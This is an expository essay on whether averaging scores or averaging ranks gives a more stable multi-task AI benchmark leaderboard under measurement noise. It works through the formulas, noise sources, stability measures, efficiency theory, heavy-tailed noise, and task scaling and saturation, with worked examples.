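# Averaging scores or averaging ranks: which gives the more stable benchmark leaderboard under noise

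## What do the two methods compute, and what does it mean for a leaderboard to be robust?

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test questions that researchers use to compare AI models. Many benchmarks combine several tasks, such as arithmetic, translation and reading comprehension, because one task covers only a small part of what people use a general-purpose model for. Testing M models on T tasks gives a table of scores with M rows and T columns. Readers mostly want a leaderboard, which orders the models from best to worst. The usual way to produce one is to average each model's scores over the tasks. The main alternative uses the scores only to rank the models on each task, then averages each model's ranks.

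In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) use terms from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, and treat each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. They call a benchmark cardinal if it averages scores, and ordinal if it uses only the models' rankings on each task. Among the large language model benchmarks they discuss, BIG-bench is cardinal and HELM is ordinal.

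### The formulas

Write s(i, t) for the score of model i on task t, with higher scores better, and r(i, t) for its rank on that task, with 1 for the best model. Then:

score average of model i = [s(i, 1) + s(i, 2) + … + s(i, T)] / T

rank average of model i = [r(i, 1) + r(i, 2) + … + r(i, T)] / T

The leaderboard sorts score averages from high to low and rank averages from low to high.

Benchmarks often publish one of two close relatives of the rank average. The mean win rate is the share of (opponent, task) pairs that a model wins, and HELM used it for its headline ordering. The Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century French voting theorist, gives a model one point for every model ranked below it on a task and adds the points up over the tasks:

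Borda count of model i = [M − r(i, 1)] + [M − r(i, 2)] + … + [M − r(i, T)]

On a complete table without ties, these are the rank average in other units. A model with rank r on a task beats M − r of its M − 1 opponents there, so averaging (M − r)/(M − 1) over the tasks gives:

mean win rate = (M − rank average) / (M − 1)

By the same count, the Borda count equals T × (M − rank average). Both quantities rise exactly when the rank average falls, so all three produce the same ordering.

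Papers use slightly different conventions, which can confuse readers comparing their numbers. Zhang and Hardt divide the wins by M instead of M − 1, which slightly lowers every win rate without changing the order. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) defines the Borda count as the sum of a model's ranks, so the lowest count wins. The treatment of ties matters more. The identity still holds if tied models share the average of the positions they occupy and each tie counts as half a win, but a formula that counts only outright wins gives models no credit for ties.

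A small made-up table shows that the two averages can disagree. Ranks stand in parentheses.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Score average | Rank average | Mean win rate | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 (1) | 78 (2) | 59 (3) | 75.7 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 3 |
| B | 70 (2) | 80 (1) | 61 (1) | 70.3 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 5 |
| C | 65 (3) | 70 (3) | 60 (2) | 65.0 | 2.67 | 0.17 | 1 |

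Model A beats B by 20 points on task 1 and loses to it by 2 points on each of the others. The score average adds up the margins and puts A first. The rank average counts places, so A's 20-point lead on task 1 is worth one place, the same as B's 2-point lead on task 2. On task 3, B's 2-point lead is worth two places because C scores between them.

Averaging scores and averaging ranks can put the same systems in opposite orders. Colombo and colleagues built a table of three systems and six tasks (lower scores are better) in which averaging the scores gives the order A, B, C and adding up the ranks gives C, B, A. One task has values between 10 and 15 while most of the others stay below 3, so A's lead on that task outweighs the results on all the others. Such differences in scale are a common reason for choosing ranks. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), a benchmark of image models,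 averages ranks because its tasks use error measures and quality measures with incompatible ranges, so an average score would have no clear meaning.

### Where measurement noise comes from

Measurement noise is the part of a score that would come out differently if someone tested the same model again on the same task with other questions, seeds or prompts. The finite number of questions is the easiest source to calculate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its makers could have written. If every answer is simply right or wrong and a model gets a share p of n questions right, then the standard error of its score, meaning the typical distance from the score it would get on the whole pool, is the binomial one:

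standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that scores 80% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.0126, or about 1.26 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 77.5% to 82.5%. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many questions. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but reading tests that ask several questions about each passage break that assumption. On one such test, DROP, Miller found that the error was about three times as large once he allowed for the grouping.

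Leaderboards depend on differences between models, and the noise in a difference is not the same as the noise in a single score. If two models near 80% each answered a separate set of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the gap would be 1.26 × √2, or about 1.8 points. Models usually answer the same questions, so an easy set raises both scores and part of the noise cancels in the gap. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and arrived at the rule of thumb that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the gap is about as large as that of one model's score. By that rule, the gap between the two models here would have a standard error of about 1.26 points.

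Anything that shifts every model's score on a task by the same amount moves all the score averages equally and changes no ranks, so only noise that affects models unevenly can reorder a leaderboard under either method. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis of leaderboards for AI agents on this distinction. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. A scaffold can change the ranking of models only if it suits some better than others. Whether that effect counts as noise depends on whether the leaderboard is meant to rank complete model-and-scaffold systems or the underlying models. Hardy and colleagues put the reliability of rankings of complete systems between 0.935 and 0.994, where 1 would be perfect. For rankings of the underlying models, which should also hold under other scaffolds, they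 got only 0.148 to 0.841, depending on the benchmark.

Scores also vary because language models normally choose their words partly by chance, so a model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), only 79% of single tests gave the same verdict under all three random seeds, although averaging over the seeds removed most of this noise. The binomial formula already covers both this randomness and the draw of questions, while repeated runs on the same questions measure only the randomness of the answers. Wang gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right and never change an answer. Repeated runs would show no noise, but another 100 questions could easily reverse the order, since each score has a standard error of 5 points.

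Someone who cares only about these questions can ignore the error from sampling them. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider set of similar questions). Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy and still be indistinguishable in generalized accuracy. Most leaderboard readers presumably want to know generalized accuracy, which has the larger error.

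Prompts and graders add noise that binomial formulas don't include. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and sorting, on eleven tasks with about 40 wordings of the instruction for each task. Scores typically varied by 2 to 6% of their value between wordings, and by 30 to 45% for a few combinations of model and task. They ranked the models by Borda count. When bge-large got its best wording on every task and the other models kept their default, it rose from fifth place to third. Ranks therefore don't automatically protect a leaderboard from this noise, but the experiment didn't include a score-averaged leaderboard, so it can't show which method is more affected.

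When another AI model grades the answers, the grader can matter more than the questions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, traced 43.8% of the variance on a sample from a safety benchmark to the choice of grader. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key and no grader, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording the grader's instructions on one question-answering task reversed about four in ten of the pairwise orderings among four models. That is an extreme case, with few models and only 100 examples per task. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), which has models build whole web applications, attributes between 73.5% and 92.5% of the variance to the tested model producing a different application each time, and little to the grader rescoring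 the same one. That study reran a single grader and did not swap it for another, so its result is compatible with large differences between graders. Adding questions does not remove a grader's preference for one model's style, so a benchmark with 10,000 questions can have tiny binomial errors and still reorder its leaders under a new grader.

### Five disturbances

A leaderboard can be robust to some kinds of change in the table but not others, and a method that is stable under one kind may be unstable under another. Five kinds matter for choosing between the two averages.

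1. Re-measurement: someone tests the same models on the same tasks again, and every cell moves a little. The organisers of a competition on detecting false statements by image-reading models imitated this by redrawing their test set 25,000 times. According to *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), the top English-language team had an average rank of 2.9 over the redraws, with a 95% interval from first place to tenth.
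2. One wrong cell: a software bug, a faulty answer key or a crashed run spoils a single score, perhaps by a great deal, and leaves the rest correct.
3. A missing task: the benchmark's makers drop a column or never thought of including it. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, took more than 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, and recomputed the score average for each of the 70 ways to keep four tasks. Six different models came out on top.
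4. A missing cell: nobody ran model C on task 2, say. C's score average then covers different tasks from A's, and the ranks on task 2 run from 1 to 2 where elsewhere they run from 1 to 3.
5. A changed set of models: a developer submits a new model or withdraws an old one. This cannot alter the order of the remaining models under the score average, whereas under the rank average it can.

Published measures of robustness do not always distinguish between these. Zhang and Hardt report a "sensitivity" for both families of benchmark, but they compute it from different disturbances. For cardinal benchmarks, they replace part of a task's answer key with random labels, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task but preserves their order. For ordinal benchmarks, they add weaker models to the comparison. Neither change should matter, but both reorder real leaderboards. Because the disturbances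 differ, a sensitivity of 0.1 for a cardinal benchmark and 0.2 for an ordinal one cannot show which average is steadier. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) uses "robustness" to mean the number of datasets on which a developer would have to train a model to lift it to first place. That concerns deliberate gaming, where someone picks the most useful cells to change, rather than untargeted noise.

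### How to measure a change in the ordering

The most direct measure looks at two models at a time. The flip probability is the chance that noise puts the truly worse of the two above the better. If the true gap between them is d and the noise in the measured gap is roughly normal with standard error e, then:

flip probability = Φ(−d / e)

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Suppose two models have true scores of 81% and 80% on a task of 1,000 questions. If they answer separate sets of questions, the error in the gap is 1.8 points and the worse model comes out ahead about 29% of the time. If they answer the same questions, the error is 1.26 points by Wang's figure, and the chance falls to about 21%. With 10,000 shared questions it drops below 1%. The same formula works for a leaderboard if d and e are the gap and its error for two score averages, or for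 two rank averages whose noise is close to normal.

For a whole leaderboard the standard measure is Kendall's τ, which compares two orderings of the same models by going through all the pairs:

τ = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs ordered differently)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones. The two orderings of the small table above, A, B, C and B, A, C, disagree on one pair out of three, so τ is 1/3. Zhang and Hardt use the same name for the share of reversed pairs, which runs from 0 for identical orderings to 1 for reversed ones, so a value of 0.25 in their paper is an ordinary τ of 0.5. *Benchmark^2* (2026) turns τ into a stability score by redrawing a benchmark's questions 100 times and averaging τ over all pairs of the resulting orderings. It counts any score above 0.7 as high stability, but at 0.7 an average of 15% of the pairs of models still change order between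 two draws.

An average over all pairs can hide a large move by a single model. The largest rank change, which is the most places any one model moves, shows such a move. Zhang and Hardt searched for the amounts of random labelling that would most disturb the score-averaged ordering of 87 models on GLUE, a language benchmark. They reversed only 11% of the pairs, but one model moved 72% of the length of the table, or about 62 places.

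Even together, these two measures can miss a change in first place, the position most readers look at. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, therefore add the probability that the top two models switch places. When they redrew HELM's questions, the full ranking was reliable, but which model came first was not. The top models on a leaderboard are often nearly equal, so τ can be close to 1 even when chance decides which of them is first.

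### A stable ordering can be wrong

A leaderboard that sorts models by name stays the same under any amount of noise, with any wrong cell, and even if every task is removed. Kendall's τ between its repetitions is always 1 and its largest rank change is always 0, but it carries no information about the models. Zhang and Hardt likewise find that the most stable benchmark on their scale is one that repeats a single task many times. Perlitz and colleagues borrow two terms from psychological testing: reliability is getting the same answer again, and validity is getting an answer to the question one meant to ask. Kendall's τ between two noisy leaderboards measures only reliability. The flip probability is stricter because it depends on which model is truly better, and alphabetical order gets about half of all pairs wrong.

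On one task, the better model is the one with the higher noise-free score. Over several tasks, the answer depends on the rule. Even if the nine scores in the small table were exact, the score average would put A first and the rank average would put B first, so more testing would not resolve the disagreement. *OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark for models of health data from wearable devices, publishes both kinds of summary for this reason, describing its score as a measure of the magnitude of improvement and its average rank as a measure of consistency across tasks. A user who wants to know how much better one model is than another has a reason to prefer the score average, provided that a point matters about equally on every task. The rank average gives a closer answer to a user who wants to know how often one model comes out ahead. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper that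 introduced HELM, observes that on a broad benchmark each of two models is nearly always better somewhere, so calling one better overall requires judging how much each of those cases should count.

The two methods can order systems differently even without noise, so a fair experiment on real tables has to compare each method's noisy ordering with the ordering that the same method gives without the noise. If the experimenter instead treats the score-averaged ordering of the full data as the truth, the rank average starts with errors unrelated to noise, and the reverse choice puts the score average at a disadvantage. Colombo and colleagues avoid the problem in their simulations by giving 20 artificial systems true abilities that rise in equal steps and are the same on every task, so both averages have the same correct ordering.

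## If every task is equally noisy, which average wastes less information?

The comparison is easiest in a setting where no task is special. Suppose that each score is a sum of three parts:

s(i, t) = ability of model i + difficulty of task t + noise

Assuming equally noisy tasks here means that a model has the same ability on every task, and a task's difficulty raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount. The noise in each cell of the table is drawn independently from one distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Under these assumptions, both averages estimate the same ranking of models by ability, so the more stable average is the one that uses more of the information in the table. Real tasks differ in scale, spread and noise, which can change the answer. Statisticians had worked out most of the theory for equal tasks by the early 1960s, for experiments that compare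 treatments on several groups of subjects. In a benchmark, the models are the treatments and the tasks are the groups.

### Two models and ten tasks

Let model A be truly better than model B by δ points. When we subtract B's score on a task from A's, the difficulty cancels and leaves δ plus the difference between two noise draws, which has standard deviation σ√2. Averaging over T tasks divides that by √T, so the flip probability from the previous section becomes:

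flip probability of the score average = Φ(−δ√T / (σ√2))

The formula is exact for normal noise and a good approximation for most other noise when there are many tasks. For example, with a gap of 1 point, ten tasks and noise of 1.265 points (rounded to 1.26 earlier), which is the binomial error of a model near 80% on 1,000 questions, the formula gives Φ(−1.77), so B comes out ahead about 3.9% of the time.

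With only two models, a ranking records only which model won each task. A wins a given task with probability Φ(δ / (σ√2)) = Φ(0.56), or about 71%. B gets the better rank average if it wins at least six of the ten tasks, which happens 3.9% of the time. The models win five tasks each another 9.1% of the time. If a coin toss settles those ties, B's chance of leading rises to about 8.5%, more than double its chance under the score average.

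A score average over six of the ten tasks would also have a flip probability of 8.5%, so ranking the two models loses about as much information as deleting four tasks. The tenth task adds nothing to the ranking, because ranking on nine tasks gives 8.5% as well. The tenth can matter only when the first nine have split 5 to 4, and then it turns a wrong lead into a tie exactly as often as it turns a right lead into one.

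Statisticians call this kind of ratio a relative efficiency. Noether (1958), in *The Efficiency of Some Distribution-Free Tests*, explains that a method with efficiency e needs 1/e times as many observations to do as well as the method it is compared with. Here the efficiency is 6/10 = 0.60 for ten tasks and 6/9 = 0.67 for nine. It approaches 2/π, or about 0.64, as the number of tasks grows and the gap shrinks.

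The calculation treats the two models' noise as independent. If the models answer the same questions, σ should cover only the noise they don't share, and by Wang's rule of thumb the gap on one task has an error of about 1.265 points instead of 1.79. The flip probabilities then fall to 0.6% for the score average and 2.6% for the rank average, so the rank average is still much more likely to flip.

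### What a ranking leaves out

Averaging ranks discards the size of the margins, and real results show how much this can matter. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006), which recommended tests based on average ranks to machine-learning researchers, reports results for four versions of C4.5, a decision-tree program, on 14 data sets. The scores measure how well each version separates two classes, and are given here on a scale where 100 is perfect. Of the two leading versions, the one with two tuned settings beats the one with a single tuned setting on six data sets, loses on five and ties on three. Its average rank is 1.964 against 2.000, a negligible gap of 0.036 with a standard error of 0.488. But four of its five losses are by less than a point, while three of its wins are by 3 points or more. Its published scores average 82.7 against 82.0, a gap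 about 1.4 times the standard error calculated from the 14 differences. The score average therefore provides some evidence of a difference where the rank average provides almost none, though it may favor the wrong version, since nobody knows which is better.

Hodges and Lehmann (1962), in *Rank Methods for Combination of Independent Experiments in Analysis of Variance*, attribute the information lost by ranking within each group to the missing comparisons between groups. On a leaderboard, each task is a group, and separate rankings never compare a margin on one task with a margin on another. Quade (1979) also calls this a waste of information when the groups are comparable.

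Their remedy still uses ranks but also compares results across tasks. It subtracts each task's mean from the scores on that task, then ranks all M × T results together. In the small table of models A, B and C from the previous section, A's result on task 1 becomes the best of the nine and B's the seventh. The average positions are 3.33 for A, 4.33 for B and 7.33 for C, so A leads, as it does under the score average. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a similar method for two models. It ranks the margins between them by size across tasks, then adds up the ranks of the margins that favour each model. With normal noise its efficiency is 3/π, or about 0.955, compared with 0.64 for ranking within each task. Both methods assume that a 5-point margin means much the same on every task, which many people choose ranks to avoid assuming.

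### Why more models make ranks more informative

Ranking the models separately on each task recovers some information about the margin between two models when other models are ranked with them. Suppose a third model, C, is about as good as A and B. On a task where A beats C and C beats B, A finishes two places ahead of B, which tends to happen when A's lead over B is large. The more models there are of similar ability, the more finely a ranking measures the distance between any two of them. A short derivation gives the size of this effect for models whose abilities are close together relative to the noise.

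Start with the random variation in the ranks. If all M models are equally able, every ordering on a task is equally likely. Each model's rank then has variance (M² − 1)/12, and any two ranks have covariance −(M + 1)/12, because one model can only move up if others move down. The variance of the difference between two ranks is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which is M(M + 1)/6. Averaging over T tasks gives:

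variance of the difference between two rank averages = M(M + 1) / (6T)

With four models and 14 tasks, the square root of this is the 0.488 in Demšar's example.

Ranks reflect a true difference between two models through how often the better one wins. If one model is better by a small amount d, it wins a task with probability of about 1/2 + d∫f², where f is the probability density of the noise and ∫f² is the area under its square. This integral measures how often two noise draws are nearly equal, which is when a small difference in ability decides the winner.

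A model's rank is 1 plus the number of models that beat it. Against each of the M − 2 other models, A's chance of winning is higher than B's by about δ∫f². In their own match, B's chance of losing exceeds A's by 2δ∫f². Adding these up:

expected difference between the rank averages of B and A ≈ (M − 2)δ∫f² + 2δ∫f² = Mδ∫f²

To compare the two methods, square each one's expected difference and divide by its variance. For the ranks this gives 6Tδ²(∫f²)² × M/(M + 1), and for the scores Tδ²/(2σ²). Both are proportional to T, so their ratio is an efficiency in Noether's sense:

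efficiency of the rank average = 12σ²(∫f²)² × M/(M + 1)

*The asymptotic efficiency of the χ²-test for a balanced incomplete block design* (van Elteren and Noether, 1959) derived this formula for Friedman's test. Milton Friedman proposed the test in 1937 to compare treatments using separate rankings. Its statistic measures how far apart the treatments' average ranks are. The standard alternative, analysis of variance, does the same with average scores. The table gives the formula's values for several kinds of noise.

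| Number of models (M) | Normal noise | Uniform noise | Double-exponential noise | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.36 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.47 | 0.85 |
| Very many | 0.955 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.864 |

The first factor, 12σ²(∫f²)², is exactly 1 for uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value within a range. It is 1.5 for double-exponential noise, which has a sharp peak and long tails.

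With normal noise and two models, the rank average needs 1/0.64 = 1.57 times as many tasks as the score average, so it needs 157 tasks to match the score average on 100. With ten closely matched models it needs about 115, and with fifty about 107. Good new tasks are expensive to write, so 57 extra would be a serious expense, though seven might not be.

But leaderboard makers usually have a fixed set of tasks and can't add more to make up for a less efficient average. Noether points out that the actual difference in performance then matters, and that it is often small even when the efficiencies differ a lot. Suppose the gap between A and B is 0.25 points, the noise is 1.265 points as before, and there are 160 tasks. The score average again has a flip probability of 3.9%. For the rank average, it is about 7.9% if A and B are the only models, 5.0% if there are ten models of nearly equal ability,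 and 4.4% if there are fifty. So with many models of nearly equal ability and normal noise, the choice of average hardly affects the stability of A's lead over B.

### Noise with heavy tails

The last column of the table shows the first factor at its smallest possible value. Hodges and Lehmann (1956), in *The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test*, proved that this factor is at least 0.864 for any shape of noise. They were studying rank tests that pool all the observations into one list, but the same expression appears in the formula for separate rankings, so the minimum there is 0.864 × M/(M + 1). Noise reaches this minimum when its density is a parabola cut off at zero. The factor has no upper limit. With many evenly matched models, averaging ranks can therefore lose the equivalent of at most about 14% of the tasks compared with averaging scores, and can gain any amount.

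The gains come from heavy tails, where extreme noise is more common than under a normal curve with the same standard deviation. A few extreme draws greatly increase σ, and with it the error of the score average, but they barely change ∫f², which depends mostly on how tightly the ordinary draws cluster. A model that scores 40 points too low on a task can't finish lower than last there, so the error hurts its rank average no more than scoring slightly below everyone else would. Gross errors such as crashed runs are an extreme case.

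A few noisier scores are enough to reverse the comparison. Suppose 19 scores out of 20 have normal noise, and the remaining one has normal noise with three times the standard deviation. The first factor is then 1.20. With five closely matched models, the two averages waste the same amount of information, and with six or more, averaging ranks wastes less.

The error from sampling benchmark questions is mostly close to normal, because a score that averages 1,000 right-or-wrong answers has nearly normal noise. Prompt wording may produce occasional large errors instead, since rewording the instructions moved a few of Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's scores far more than the rest. If a leaderboard's noise comes mainly from sources like this, normal theory probably overstates how well averaging scores works.

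Averaging ranks can waste less information than averaging scores, even though the ranks are calculated from the scores. Ranks can't contain more information than the scores, because no calculation on data can add information about the quantity being estimated (the data processing inequality). But averaging is not always the best way to use the scores. It is the best way when the noise is normal. With double-exponential noise and many models, a method designed for that noise would have an efficiency of 2 relative to the score average, compared with 1.5 for ranks. Ranking does discard information in that case, but the score average still does worse because it gives too much weight to extreme scores.

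### When the models are far apart

The factor M/(M + 1) depends on the strong assumption that all M models are close together relative to the noise. In the example with 160 tasks and fifty models, this fails if the other 48 models all score at least 10 points above or below A and B. Noise of 1.265 points almost never closes a gap that large, so A and B finish next to each other on practically every task, and the difference between their ranks is plus or minus one. The rank average is then back to counting wins between the two models, and its flip probability rises from 4.4% back to about 7.9%. The advantage of averaging ranks over counting wins depends on how many models sometimes finish between A and B, and even a long leaderboard can have very few such models around any given position.

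This weakens the case for ranks on a benchmark with a wide range of models, where the formula with M = 50 would suggest that ranking loses almost no information. The loss may well be small among the leading models, which are often bunched together. But when two models are far from all the others, the rest of the table adds little information for comparing them.

The gap between A and B can also be large relative to the noise. Noether reports that, for normal noise, the efficiency of counting wins then falls slowly from 0.64 towards 0.50. Both methods rarely make mistakes in that range. With ten tasks and a gap of 2 points instead of 1, the flip probabilities are about 0.02% for averaging scores and 0.3% for counting wins.

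### What happened on real data sets

In theory, score averages have the advantage when the usual assumptions hold, including normal noise. Demšar doubted that these assumptions hold in machine learning, and checked by experiment. He ran seven learning algorithms on forty real data sets, then repeatedly drew ten of the data sets and tested whether the algorithms differed significantly. He varied how strongly the draw favoured data sets on which one algorithm did well, which made the algorithms look more or less similar, and repeated the draw a thousand times for each setting.

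For pairs of algorithms, counting wins was much weaker than the other tests, as the theory for M = 2 predicts. The Wilcoxon test, which ranks margins across data sets, found significant differences more often than the t-test on average scores in almost every comparison. Friedman's test also found more differences than analysis of variance when several algorithms were fairly similar. Demšar took this as a sign of outliers or other violations of the assumptions behind tests on averages.

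The two methods differed less in an older comparison. In 1940, Friedman applied his own test and analysis of variance to 56 problems, and by Demšar's account they agreed on whether there was a significant difference in 50. Of the other six, Friedman's test alone found a significant difference in four, and analysis of variance alone in two.

Demšar's results support averaging ranks, but they are only indirect evidence about measurement noise. His tests assume that the score on each data set is reliable, and the variation they deal with comes from algorithms doing relatively better on some data sets than on others. A heavy tail in this variation means one algorithm does unusually well or badly on a few data sets. Repeating the measurements would leave that pattern in place, so it is little evidence of whether the leaderboard would stay the same in a re-test on the same tasks. Demšar also had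 no independent record of which algorithms were truly better, so he could count how often a test found a difference but not how often it was right.

### When someone measures the comparisons directly

Everything so far concerns ranks computed from scores. Some benchmarks instead have a judge pick the better of two answers. The data processing inequality doesn't apply to the choice between scoring answers and comparing them, because a comparison is a new measurement with its own noise.

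Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with people in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each experiment had 100 workers. Some gave numbers, such as the distance between two cities, while others saw the same questions in pairs and picked the larger answer. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons so they could count errors the same way for both groups. Direct comparisons were faster in all seven experiments and also had fewer errors, though in some the difference in errors was small. For city distances, the error rate was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for those derived from numbers. For counting spelling mistakes, it was 40% against 46%.

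A comparison yields less information than a number, so it isn't necessarily better overall just because it has fewer errors. Shah and colleagues took three of the experiments and repeatedly estimated the true values from five workers' comparisons and from five workers' numbers. For city distances, the comparisons gave about half the squared error of the numbers (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, where the error rates had been similar, the numbers did slightly better (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons recovered the true order of the items better in all three experiments, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.55 against 0.09 for city distances and 0.28 against 0.13 for spelling.

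They also proved that the smallest achievable error shrinks at the same rate for both kinds of measurement as people collect more data. The better choice therefore depends on how noisy each kind is, not on the number of items or measurements. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives the two kinds separate noise levels for the same reason. The theorem doesn't give the break-even point, because its upper and lower limits on the error from comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000, so the noise has to be measured. Shah and colleagues advise collecting a few judgements of each kind on items whose true values are known, and choosing comparisons if their noise is low enough. Their evidence comes from human judges, and an AI grader that produces a score and a preference by much the same process might not show the same advantage.

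## What happens when tasks differ in scale, spread or noise?

In the model of equal tasks, every task has the same noise and the same gaps between models. Real benchmarks mix easy tasks with hard ones, short tests with long ones, and percentages with game scores. Averaging scores and averaging ranks then both give some tasks more influence over the ordering, even though each formula counts every task once.

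### Hidden task weights

One model's lead over another in the score average is the sum of its leads on the separate tasks, divided by T. If models are typically 10 points apart on one task and 1 point apart on another, the first task contributes ten times as much to the overall lead. A task's hidden weight in a score average is therefore proportional to its spread. Zhang and Hardt's random labels have their effect by changing this weight, since they narrow the gaps on one task and so give the others more influence.

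The same problem affects indices that rank countries and universities, as Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) explain in *Ratings and rankings*. In their opening example, a dean rates staff on publications, teaching and office work, and averages the three measures with equal weights. The measures are uncorrelated and have variances of 7, 1 and 1. Publications then account for 7/9 of the variance of the average, or 78%, and the other two for 1/9 each. (The paper prints 1/63 for these two, which is a slip.)

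Equal variances would not fully solve the dean's problem. If teaching and office work have a correlation of 0.7 and neither is correlated with publications, the squared correlation with the average is 0.66 for each of them and 0.23 for publications. Correlation between tasks affects rank averages too, because two tasks that test nearly the same skill rank the models in nearly the same order.

Zhai and colleagues (2019) found several such implicit weights in VTAB, a set of 19 image tasks they introduced in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*. Some tasks share the same images, and the range of scores differs from task to task. Dehghani and colleagues add that averaging favours tasks on which models are still far from the maximum score.

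Averaging ranks removes the differences in spread between tasks. On a task without ties, the ranks of M models are the numbers from 1 to M in some order, so their variance is always (M² − 1)/12. With ten models, the standard deviation is 2.87 places on every such task, even if the models are equally good and chance alone produced the ranking.

### A saturated task

Equal weights can do harm when one task no longer separates the models. This made-up table shows four models' scores on two tasks of 1,000 questions each, with ranks in parentheses.

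| Model | Saturated task | Other task | Score average | Rank average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.1 (1) | 40 (4) | 69.05 | 2.5 |
| B | 98.0 (2) | 50 (3) | 74.0 | 2.5 |
| C | 97.9 (3) | 60 (2) | 78.95 | 2.5 |
| D | 97.8 (4) | 70 (1) | 83.9 | 2.5 |

A score near 98% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.44 points, which is more than the 0.3-point range on the saturated task. Scores on the other task have standard errors of about 1.5 points and are spaced 10 points apart. The score average depends mostly on that task and puts D clearly first. The rank average counts A's 0.1-point lead over B as one place, the same as B's 10-point lead over A, so all four models tie.

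Any re-test would break the tie, and the new ranking would depend on noise in the saturated task. Suppose the models are actually equally good on that task, so that all 24 orderings are equally likely, while their order on the other task stays fixed. Under the rank average, D then holds first place alone in 11 of the 24 cases, shares it in 6 and loses it in 7. Under the score average, even C, the closest rival, would overtake D only a few times in a million re-tests.

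Saturated tasks are common. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) rated 60 benchmarks with an index that approaches 1 when the top models become statistically indistinguishable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, counts 29 of the 60 as having high or very high saturation. The index uses only the five best models, according to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), so some of these benchmarks may still separate weaker models well. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, as one would expect if saturation is partly due to measurement noise.

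Ranks can be unreliable when models' scores are close together, even if the scores aren't near the maximum. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) resampled the results of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. The 80% interval for rank ran from first to sixth for each of the two leaders, and from fifth to twenty-first for each of the models tied at positions 9 and 10. If a rank average includes such a benchmark, sampling noise alone can move a model many places on that benchmark.

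### A task on a much larger scale

Averaging scores fails when a noisy task has much larger numbers than the others. Suppose A beats B by 5 points on each of nine accuracy tasks, with a standard error of 1.8 points in each gap. The tenth task is a video game on which both truly average 3,000 points, with a standard error of 400 in the gap. A's expected lead in the score average is 45/10 = 4.5 points, but the standard error of that lead is 40, nearly all of it from the game. B comes out ahead about 45% of the time. With ranks, A and B are equally likely to win the game, but it counts as only one task in ten, so A practically always comes out ahead overall.

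A leaderboard can be stable even when one task has a large scale. If the game had large true score gaps and little noise, the score average would be very stable, but it would just reproduce the game's ranking.

This problem occurs in real benchmarks of Atari games. Researchers usually express each score relative to a human player's, but Dehghani and colleagues report that a few games still dominate the mean. On one of them, Atlantis, AI agents score orders of magnitude higher than people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that outlying tasks also dominated the mean when scores were measured relative to those of PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

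Any strictly increasing transformation of a task's scores, such as taking logarithms, leaves every rank on that task unchanged, so rescaling the tasks in Colombo and colleagues' simulation could not affect the orderings based on ranks. The order by average score can change, even when both scales are reasonable. Suppose A scores 98% and 60% on two tasks, and B scores 90% and 70%. B has the higher average, 80% against 79%. If we express the same results as the odds of a right answer, A has 49 and 1.5, and B has 9 and 2.3. Now A has the higher average, 25.3 against 5.7. Each model wins one task on either scale, so their average ranks stay tied at 1.5.

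### Rescaling the scores

Several kinds of rescaling remove the units while keeping the relative sizes of the gaps within a task. Standardising subtracts a task's mean from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation across models. Every task then has a variance of 1, so a game scored in thousands no longer dominates the average. *YNTP-100* (2025), a benchmark of how well models imitate individual people's writing, applies the same formula across users to combine six measures with different scales.

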